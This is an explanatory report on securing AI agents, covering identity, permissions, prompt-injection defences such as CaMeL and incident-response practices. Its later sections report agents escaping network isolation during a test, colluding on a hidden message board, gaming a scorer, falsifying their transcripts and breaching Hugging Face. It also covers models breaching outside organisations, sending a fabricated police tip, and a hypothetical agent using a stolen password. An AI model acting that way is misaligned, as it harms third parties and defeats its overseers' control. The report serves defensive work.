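Suppose the finance manager gives the assistant her own login. The ledger's log then shows that she looked up Harrow Paper at 10:14 and requested a payment a minute later. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log doesn't show whether an employee acted herself, an agent acted on her behalf, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

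Sharing the manager's login removes all four distinctions. The login authenticates the manager, not the assistant, and authorises everything she can do, including changing bank details. The log records only the manager, so it shows no delegation. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, she may take the blame for something she never saw, or blame the assistant for something she did herself.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, says people commonly give agents their credentials. It describes this as especially serious in finance and health care, where a party must not be able to deny a transaction afterwards. Agents that run on a person's own computer under that person's account cause the same problem, even if nobody deliberately shared a password.

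Giving the agent a service account, a login made for programs, isn't enough either. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a procurement assistant whose developers, short of time, take the plausible shortcut of reusing an existing service account with broad permissions. The assistant places orders beyond its authority and changes suppliers' bank details while supposedly correcting data, and the finance system approves the changes automatically. The assistant has no named sponsor, so no particular person is responsible for deciding what it should be able to do.

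An agent's identity also needs to be kept up to date. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports three risks identified by the Kantara Initiative, an identity organisation: identities that remain after their agents are gone, unused credentials that still work, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its authorisation stays the same. Identity drift could occur when the invoice company connects a currency converter to its assistant. The assistant's name, its login and the finance manager's understanding of what she had approved would all stay the same.

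### NIST's tenets for agent identity

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project in February to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten tenets based partly on them, which Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their combined requirements:

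- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
- Investigators can trace the agent back to whoever launched it.
- The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, holds its actions.

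Separating permission from decision matters most for prompt injection. If the model's output can widen the assistant's permissions, a stranger's email can widen them by influencing that output. When fixed code controls permissions, the email can change only what the assistant requests. NIST doesn't expect any single tenet to be sufficient. To stop a confused deputy, for example, it calls for combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions (the same facts always give the same answer).

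The tenets are design goals, since NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet every one. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, described part of this gap in its comments to NIST, saying that agents expect fine-grained answers from access systems that are still maturing. Respondents to NIST's separate request on agent security broadly agreed that its existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets with commercial products and then publish a practice guide. The demonstrations should show more clearly what the tenets achieve and cost.

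### Effective permission

An agent's effective permission is what remains when three limits apply at once:

effective permission = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs.

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action must be in all three sets. Suppose the finance manager may pay any registered supplier up to £10,000 and may change suppliers' bank details. The assistant may search the ledger and request payments of up to £5,000 to registered suppliers. Its task is to request payment of each of today's invoices that matches an unpaid order, for the amount on the order.

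| Request | Manager may? | Assistant may? | Task needs it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,840 to Harrow Paper's account in the ledger, matching its order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| £6,200 to another registered supplier, matching its order | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| £900 to a registered supplier that has no order | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change Harrow Paper's account number in the ledger | Yes | No | No | Refused |
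| £1,840 to the account number in the fraudster's email | No | No | No | Refused |

For sums of money, the intersection is the smallest limit. Harrow Paper can receive min(£10,000, £5,000, £1,840), or £1,840.

Only the task limit stops the £900 payment. It is also the hardest limit to set, because companies usually attach access rules to people and programs, whose jobs change slowly, while a task may last five minutes. Somebody has to specify which permissions the task needs. If a model does this after reading the supplier's email, text in the email could cause it to add permissions. The specification must therefore come from the manager's request or from standing rules, before any untrusted text arrives.

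The formula doesn't suit every agent. A help-desk agent that resets passwords has to do something its users can't do themselves, so intersecting its permissions with theirs would leave it useless. Such an agent acts on its employer's authority, and its code must check separately that each user is entitled to the result. A confused deputy is most likely to appear in this arrangement.

### Passing authority on

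The payment agent can move money from the company's account, perhaps up to £50,000 a day. When the assistant asks it to pay Harrow Paper, it should be able to use only a sliver of that power: one transfer of £1,840, to one account, within the next ten minutes. Suppose the payment agent then asks a screening agent to check the payee against a sanctions list. The screening agent needs the payee's name and perhaps the sum, but no power to pay. At each step, the new authority is

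what the sender holds ∩ what the sender passes on ∩ what the receiver may do,

so it can stay the same or shrink but never grow.

This rule limits each action but not the total across actions. If the payment agent gave the same £1,840 authority to three helpers and each used it once, £5,520 would leave the account although no helper had exceeded its limit. To prevent this, the authority has to be single-use, and the bank or another shared service has to record when it has been used.

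Older access tokens tend to carry coarse permissions such as "make payments". NIST points to newer specifications that could support narrower ones. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission as narrow as one payment to one payee. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the details of a delegation along a chain of people and agents, so that authority narrows as it is passed along.

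Long chains of delegation remain difficult. WorkOS, which sells login software, says NIST left open the question of how one agent delegates to a second and then a third. The project also did not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The invoice company has a contract with its payment provider, so the provider may fall within the project's initial scope, but the company can't see which other agents the provider uses.

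SpruceID, another identity vendor, proposed in its comments to NIST that every agent's chain of delegation should lead back to a responsible legal person. A technical record can show that the chain exists, but what responsibility follows is a legal question. According to Biometric Update, existing delegation law developed around human representatives such as estate agents. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, pointed out that legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations, which would be little use to a company that pays by bank transfer.

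### Short-lived credentials

Many agents prove their right to use a service with an API key, a long string of characters that works until someone cancels it. Others use a bearer token, which may specify some limits but works for any program that presents it. NIST warns that neither proves who is presenting it, and that both are often stored unprotected in settings files and logs. This is a practical danger with agents because they read many files. Biometric Update reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another.

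A safer token expires within minutes, works for only one service and permits only one kind of action. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, a further safeguard, ties the token to a private key. The assistant signs each request with the key but never sends the key, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it.

These measures protect a credential from people who shouldn't have it, but they don't stop an agent from using its own valid token to request a fraudulent payment, which takes about a second. Expiry also helps less if the agent can get a new token at any time. In that case, the issuing service has to check the agent's task before it issues each token, and the company needs a quick way to stop the service from issuing more.

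### Sandboxes and network allowlists

The invoice company could sandbox the assistant by running it in a container, an isolated environment that holds only the files it needs, and deleting the container after each batch of invoices. A malicious program that arrived in an attachment would then have no payroll files to steal and would be deleted with the container.

Code that enforces limits has to run outside the part of the system that an attacker might take over. Pirch and colleagues found that all four open-source agents in their study controlled file access at the same privilege level as input processing, so an attacker who took over the input-processing code could interfere with the file rules. The agents also kept some of their security guidance in text files for the model to read, and later text in the context can override it.

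A network allowlist names the addresses that the software may contact and blocks all others. For the assistant, the list might contain the mailbox, the ledger, the payment provider and the company that runs the model. If the model followed an instruction to send the ledger to an unlisted website, the transfer would fail. According to the National Law Review, the incident guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026 recommends strict allowlists routed through a monitored gateway. The guidance also advises operators to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

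But an allowlist restricts only where data can go, not what is sent. EchoLeak sent stolen text out through a Microsoft service that the browser's rules permitted. The assistant's mail server has to be on the list, and the assistant can email anyone through it. The company could allow mail only to registered suppliers, which would keep a supplier's prices from strangers but not from rivals that are also registered. The list also blocks some useful work, such as checking a new supplier's website before raising a query.

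### Checks on individual actions

Attribute-based access control can, to some extent, distinguish good payments from bad ones. Sandboxes and allowlists don't, because both kinds of payment use the same tool and address. Attribute-based access control allows or denies each request based on facts about the requester, action, target and circumstances. A role-based rule might let every finance agent make payments, whereas an attribute-based rule could permit a payment only if the payee is registered, the sum is at most £5,000, the order is unpaid and the assistant has requested less than £20,000 that day.

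AgentGuard, an access-control framework from Luo and colleagues, places such a check between an agent and its tools. A small client, which takes about ten lines of code to add, intercepts each tool call and sends its details to a separate server. The server checks them against policies that may refer to the agent's identity, the tool's inputs, the destination and the session's history. It then allows the call, blocks it or requires a person's review, and the client enforces that decision. The policies stay the same even if an email changes the agent's plan, because the server is separate from the agent's planning.

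Only part of AgentGuard has this independence. Besides fixed rules and human review, the server can ask a language model whether a call looks safe, which brings back the weakness that the rules avoid. Luo and colleagues also report no test results, so their paper shows that such a system can be built but not how many attacks it would stop.

Several organisations told NIST that agents need at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model. According to the Technology Policy Institute, they include the AI company Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and the security firms Elastic and CrowdStrike. Some of them sell security products, but the failures of model-based defences under adaptive attack are independent evidence for their position.

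But good rules are hard to write. The £5,000 limit would allow two payments of £4,900 for one invoice unless a check on the daily total or the order's status blocked the second. The rules also need exceptions for part deliveries, credit notes and corrected invoices, any of which an attacker might fake. Without these exceptions, staff will have to handle those cases by hand, and if there are enough of them, someone will probably loosen the rule.

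### Tracking where data came from

A rule that requires a registered account number checks only the number. Data-flow tracking also records how the number reached the request. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which combines this tracking with a strict separation between planning a task and reading untrusted text.

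Suppose the finance manager types "pay today's Harrow Paper invoice if it matches an order". CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model receives the manager's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an order number, looks up the order and pays the amount due to the account on record.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes its tool calls.
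3. To extract the order number, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only fill in the field that the program asked for.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may receive it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with policies that people have written. One policy might be that an account number for a payment must come from the ledger.

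A command hidden in the email can't add a step, because the model that planned the steps never received the email. If the email contains a new account number, the program won't use it, and the policy would reject it anyway. The policy would also reject a reply containing a rival's prices, because the label on those prices excludes Harrow Paper.

The email still chooses the order number. A fraudster with a stolen supplier login could name a real unpaid order and have it paid early. If a strict policy refused every payment that depends on an email, the assistant could pay nothing. The company therefore has to allow emails limited influence, for instance by letting them select from unpaid orders but never supply a payee or a sum. The privileged model also reads the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description could alter the program itself.

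On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which the agent's data contains injections, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Debenedetti and colleagues call CaMeL's security provable. This claim is about the design, and it holds only for attacks that the policies exclude and only if the interpreter works correctly. It doesn't cover a quarantined model misreading an invoice, or an email that causes a false summary but no forbidden action.

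A company with routine tasks might accept losing seven percentage points. Sequeira and Iqbal, who promote a rival defence, cite CaMeL's score of zero on open-ended tasks. That score is consistent with CaMeL's design. CaMeL writes its plan before it reads anything, so the plan can't easily include a step that only the reading would suggest, such as asking a supplier about an unexpected delivery charge.

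Other defences set their limits in different ways. Sequeira and Iqbal's criticisms of them are useful, though again they come from a competitor:

| Defence | What sets the limits | Main cost, according to Sequeira and Iqbal |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A program written from the user's request | Slow, and too rigid for open-ended tasks |
| Progent | Policies in a special language | Someone must write and check policies for each agent |
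| DRIFT | A planned sequence of steps and a checklist of inputs | Depends on how well the plan predicts the task, and uses three models |
| FIDES | Confidentiality and integrity labels on data | Every agent must fit a fixed labelling scheme |

Agent-Sentry, a 2026 system, learns from past runs, so it needs neither a policy nor a plan. It distinguishes sources that the company controls, such as an address book, from those that outsiders can write to, such as incoming mail. Each proposed action passes through up to three checks. First, a classifier compares the sequence of steps and the sources of the inputs with known patterns. If the result is unclear, fixed code allows the action when its sensitive values are already known and come from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining actions by comparing them with the user's request.

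Agent-Sentry blocked over 96% of attacks and preserved up to 96.4% of the agent's usefulness on a dataset with about 30 times as many user prompts as existing benchmarks. Agent-Sentry's designers built that dataset, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. These results also don't show that Agent-Sentry outperforms CaMeL, which completed 77% of tasks, because an agent can still fail at a legitimate task that Agent-Sentry allows.

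Agent-Sentry is more flexible than CaMeL but depends more on the model. CaMeL's interpreter records the source of each value, whereas Agent-Sentry has the agent report whether it copied, derived or generated each value, and from which source. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these reports aren't fully trustworthy on their own. A hijacked model might claim that the fraudster's account number came from the ledger. Code could catch this by searching the ledger for the number, but a claim about a value derived from several documents would be harder to check.

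No tracking system can secure a task that takes a sensitive value, such as a payment account, only from untrusted data. Sequeira and Iqbal note that some prompts in the existing benchmarks leave sensitive inputs entirely to untrusted text. "Pay the bill in this email to the account it gives" would be such a prompt. Legitimate and fraudulent payments then have the same steps and sources, so the system must either refuse both or allow both. The invoice company avoids this problem only because its ledger holds an independent record of the account.

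### Meta's Rule of Two

A company without the staff to build such a system may want a simpler test. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, allows an agent no more than two of three properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than the outward channel in Willison's condition for data theft, so the rule covers fraudulent payments as well as leaks. The invoice assistant has all three properties, so it needs supervision under the rule.

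Now suppose the company splits the job into two sessions. In the morning, the assistant reads emails, searches the ledger and saves notes, but can't send anything or request payments. In the afternoon, it starts with an empty context, reads the notes and the ledger, and requests payments without opening any email. Each session seems to have two properties. But if one of the morning's emails claimed that Harrow Paper had changed banks, the assistant will read that claim in the notes in the afternoon.

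Whether this arrangement passes depends on how the company classifies a note. If the note is internal data, the afternoon session has no untrusted input and may run alone, but if it is still a stranger's claim, the session has all three properties. Saving a note also arguably counts as changing something, in which case the morning session fails. Counting properties can't settle how to classify the note, because that depends on where its contents came from. A label recording the claim's origin would settle it, provided the label stayed with the claim when the assistant saved it.

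An agent that passes the test can still cause harm. For example, an assistant that reads only the company's own records might pay an invoice twice. The rule is still valuable as a first screening, because a manager can use it to identify the agents that most need stronger controls in a few minutes.

### Human approval

The Rule of Two's fallback is supervision, which many companies would take to mean that someone clicks "approve" before each payment. NIST warns that frequent requests cause consent fatigue. It compares them to attacks in which a criminal with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one. An agent that keeps asking for permission can train its user to accept in the same way, without any attacker. NIST gives no figures for this effect.

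Evidence from web browsers suggests that fatigue isn't inevitable. In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) examined over 25 million security warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. People clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of its warnings about insecure connections. The type and design of a warning seem to matter a great deal.

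Those figures describe what users did, but they don't measure how often a careful reviewer would spot a harmful request. Research on visual search comes closer to that question. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

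If payment reviewers behaved similarly, they would be worst at finding rare fraud. Suppose the company receives 30 invoices a day over 260 working days a year, and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. That makes about eight fraudulent invoices a year among 7,800. A reviewer who missed 7% of them would let one through roughly every two years, while one who missed 30% would let through more than two a year. Checking an account number isn't much like searching a picture, so these numbers only illustrate how the effect could matter.

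A reviewer also needs accurate details of the action being approved. The successful attacks in the 2026 contest on indirect injection left no clue in the agent's final reply, so a person who relied on that reply would have missed them all. The model's description of a payment is the least reliable information to show, so the approval screen should instead show the account number and sum directly from the pending tool call, next to the ledger record.

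The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature, which lets an agent ask its user for further information, creates another security risk. NIST points out that the agent might ask for a password, which would let it impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but people accustomed to answering an agent's questions may not notice that a request for a password is different.

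A person can reduce the number of prompts by approving a plan in advance. NIST mentions AI providers' work on such "flight plans". The finance manager could approve "match today's invoices to orders and pay those that match" once each morning and handle only the exceptions. Her approval would cover the steps but not the values filled in later, so code would still have to check every payee and amount.

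Human review would do more good on changes to suppliers' bank details. There might be only a few of these a month, so a reviewer would have time to call the supplier's known number. Fraud will also be much more common among these changes than among ordinary payments, so the reviewer has reason to expect it.

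## Unauthorised actions and incident response

Access rules and approval screens restrict the actions that somebody foresaw. An agent may get round an obstacle in a way nobody considered, and the company then has to stop the agent, work out what it did and repair the damage. Security teams' existing incident procedures mostly assume an intruder. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents that an organisation's own agent causes.

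### What counts as an SI control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "SI control incident" for an event that meets four conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise a policy, control or security measure, whether explicit or implicit.
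- The operator imposed that measure to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight.

Such an incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An operator who sets a goal does not direct every step towards it. If telling the invoice assistant to "have the valid invoices paid" counted as directing everything it did to get them paid, hardly any action would count as uninstructed.

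US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates the law or security policies. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both. If a company's AI assistant broke into a supplier's website unprompted, the company would have a control incident and the supplier a cybersecurity incident.

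The two definitions overlap. The legal definition includes violations of acceptable-use policies, so an assistant that misused a password inside its own company could meet both. The agencies also list an agent exploiting a misconfiguration among their examples "outside of cyber domains", though most security teams would record that as a cybersecurity incident. In practice, the new term mainly adds a task for investigators, who have to find out what the agent accessed and also explain why it did so without being told to.

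### Three difficult cases

Suppose an email contains hidden text that orders the assistant to send out a price list, and the assistant does so. This is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection, or from a deliberately backdoored model, as instructed. A plain lie is harder to classify. Suppose a fraudster writes only that Harrow Paper has a new bank account, and the assistant pays into it. The fraudster is surely an adversarial source, but the email gave no instruction, and it is debatable whether a false statement "directs" a payment. Responders who discover the payment won't yet know whether an email caused it, so they have to stop the assistant before they can classify the incident.

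Suppose the ledger rejects the assistant's login, so the assistant finds the finance manager's password in an old email and uses it to have the invoices paid. Every payment is correct, but using the password was uninstructed and compromised an implicit control, because the company gave the assistant its own login and so implied that it should use no other. Whether this was an incident depends on what counts as "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity scores and leave a common scale for future work.

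OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes a real example. On 13 May, during a training run, an agent looking for a missing file used a login token that was already exposed on the public internet. The token belonged to a user of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An organisation could reasonably rate that single use as a near-miss. Two months later, agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to help break into Hugging Face's systems.

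An agent may also act on another agent's suggestion. Suppose the payment agent, unprompted, tells the assistant that small invoices go through faster, and the assistant splits a £6,000 invoice in two to stay under its £5,000 limit. The idea came from neither the assistant's operator nor an attacker, and the definition leaves unclear whether another agent can be an "adversarial source". If it can, then when 700 agents follow one agent's suggestion to attack a company, all 700 count as instructed, and only the suggestion itself counts as uninstructed. The definition's phrase "one or more SI agents" supports a more sensible reading, in which the group's conduct is a single incident. Investigators would then trace the suggestion to its origin, and the agents would count as hijacked only if it began with an attacker's text rather than with an agent.

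### The attack on Hugging Face

The example of 700 agents comes from a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. Agents built on these models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents then ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

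OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the tests ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had left out the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that its public products have, in order to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

| Date in 2026 | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
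| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that a shared internal service has been taken over and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
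| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Hugging Face thus heard from OpenAI nine days after the compromise of its systems began, and had by then found the intrusion itself.

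OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and the attack grew out of a joint effort to fool the program that scored the test.

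The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their tasks but joined anyway. The messages did not make joining inevitable. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes the case of one agent that called the activity malicious and took no part.

The two August reports give different motives for the agents' actions. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online, which is also how Fortune (2026) explained the attack in July. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. Hugging Face needs the same repairs in either case, but OpenAI's repairs depend on the motive, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are looking for information about the scorer.

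Sources also disagree about how far OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The combination may have been rare, but that description needs qualifying because OpenAI's own chronology shows that agents had been using the message board and reaching the internet for weeks beforehand.

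Critics have questioned the outside investigation too. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact any non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, it formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's own response. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admit that they made some judgement calls in the drafting partly out of concern that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions without a note in the text. Their evidence on how the agents behaved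 is therefore much better than the public evidence on how OpenAI responded, which comes mostly from OpenAI.

METR has since called for fuller investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that one could take months.

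### Other incidents of 2026

The chief operating officer of Mitiga lists further cases in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He thinks the total is probably over 80, but this is his own tally, and Mitiga sells security services.

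| Developer | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency | 84 days from the breach until OpenAI notified Australia |
| Anthropic | A model sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July | 72 days until anyone detected it |
| Google | Gemini breached three companies in May | About four months until Google confirmed it |

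Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest test to April, so at least one breach may have gone undisclosed for three months or more. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, including a security vendor's.

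The delays in these cases measure different things, since a developer can detect an incident long before it tells the victim, or confirm one that the victim already knows about. They are all long compared with the nine days in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI could match its findings against the victim's public disclosure.

The conditions also differed. OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards for ExploitGym. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the machines in Anthropic's tests connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. TechRadar says only that the Medicare, Philadelphia and Google cases occurred during training or testing.

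Anthropic's case shows another weakness in the definition of a control incident. If a test directs a model to break into a company that is meant to be simulated but turns out to be real, the operator did in a sense direct the break-in. The failure would lie more in the operator's set-up than in any departure by the model from its instructions. The Philadelphia tip is easier to classify because it involved no break-in. If nobody told the model to contact the police, the tip was an unauthorised communication with an outside party, which the agencies name as a type of control incident.

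### Preparing for incidents and detecting them

The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They build on NIST's general guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Much of the preparation, such as least privilege, network allowlists and drills, would be familiar to any security team.

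Under practice 1, on technical controls, NIST, NSA and CISA add measures that reflect how agents behave. Operators should restrict messages between agents to intended channels, state the limits of each task in the agent's instructions, and decide in advance which events will trigger an automatic response. Under practice 2, on staff and organisation, operators should define severity levels, give outsiders a way to report incidents, and work with independent auditors. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the risk before a training run, test or deployment starts.

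Deciding in advance when to stop a system matters because the person on duty may lack the context to judge. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders already knew that agents were using an improvised message board, and they let the run continue. They would not have had to make that judgment if there had been a rule to stop any run in which agents communicated outside intended channels. The invoice company could write a similar rule to disconnect the assistant if it used a login other than its own.

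Practice 3 covers monitoring. The National Law Review lists four layers to watch: the model, the harness (the software that runs the agent), the host computer and the network. Operators can also plant canaries, decoys that no legitimate task would touch. In the ledger, a canary might be a fictitious supplier, and any request to pay it would reveal a fault or an intrusion.

Under practice 4, operators protect the monitors. Agents should have no access to logs about themselves, and staff should attack the monitors to find their weaknesses. A monitor built on a language model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, and the agencies recommend treating an agent's output as a possible attack on its monitor.

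### Responding when the agent's account is unreliable

Investigators can ask an agent what happened, as they would ask a clerk in a fraud inquiry, but its answer is more generated text and may be wrong even if nobody has tampered with anything. In the Hugging Face case, agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places, always on a small scale. Under Practice 5, on evidence, people should therefore verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's model family should cross-check them. Both checks are difficult when there is so much material. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

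Better evidence comes from systems that the agent could not write to, and these usually belong to several organisations. After a suspicious payment by the invoice assistant, the evidence might be spread like this:

| Who holds it | Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Emails, prompts, tool calls and ledger access | What the assistant read and requested, and under which login |
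| The model's developer | The exact model version | Whether the same model does it again |
| The payment provider | Incoming requests and the payment agent's steps | What the provider received and how its agent handled it |
| The bank | The transfer | Where the money went |

These records may not last long. Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), says that firewall records of traffic to AI services are often the first to disappear. Clients have repeatedly taken three days to discover that they did not keep the logs they thought they had. TechRadar describes 90 days as a typical retention period. A victim that kept logs for 90 days and heard about a breach after 84 would have six days to save the earliest records. If it heard after four months, those records would already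 be gone.

Investigators also need the version of the model involved in the incident. A developer may update or withdraw a model within months, and a newer one may behave differently in the same situation. Practice 5 therefore includes preserving the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), intermediate versions of the model, the test environment and the tool calls that the software rejected. Most companies that use agents don't hold the weights. The invoice company, for example, can record only the model's version name, its instructions and tool descriptions, and everything it received, and ask the developer to keep that version available.

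Even an exact copy of the system may not repeat the failure. If an agent uses a stolen password in one run out of 300, investigators would need roughly 900 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would learn very little from ten runs in which it didn't happen.

Practice 6 covers shutting agents down. Speed matters more than in many investigations because some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. A bank may not recover a transfer, and a price list sent to a competitor cannot be made secret again. MeriTalk reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The practices therefore call for automatic shutdown and for pausing similar agents, which may share the fault.

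Stopping one program may not be enough, because an agent can hold access to many services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes containment by authorisation, in which responders revoke the agent's permissions everywhere rather than only isolating one machine. Responders also have to find what the agent left behind. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents built on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported that the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

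### Recovery and reporting

Under practice 7, before agents restart, the operator should rebuild from versions known to be clean, repair the weaknesses the agents used, and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator should also replay the recorded incident to see whether the strengthened controls would now catch it. Repair alone is not always enough. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found, resumed testing on 7 July, and lost control again the next day through a different weakness. Replaying the June incident might not have revealed that weakness, but a control on communication between agents would not have depended on OpenAI knowing about it.

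For incidents that happen during training, the National Law Review describes "training-safe recovery", which means avoiding repairs that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. For example, if developers penalised a model each time its written reasoning mentioned breaking a rule, the model might learn to break the rule without mentioning it.

Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting. Under practice 8, operators should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including those whose systems were only a stepping stone, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. Under practice 9, operators must meet any legal duties to report to government, and can then volunteer details of incidents and near-misses to NIST and NSA. Under practice 10, as summarised by The Vanguard USA, they inform the public where appropriate and as early as feasible, wording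 that leaves a developer much room to decide when. The same outlet mentions a Senate bill that would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

### Whether the practices neglect outsiders

Mitiga's executive objects in TechRadar that the practices address developers, while the victims are other organisations. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent when the incident affected it. He adds that the list of layers to monitor omits identity, meaning the logins, tokens and access grants that a deployed agent uses to act.

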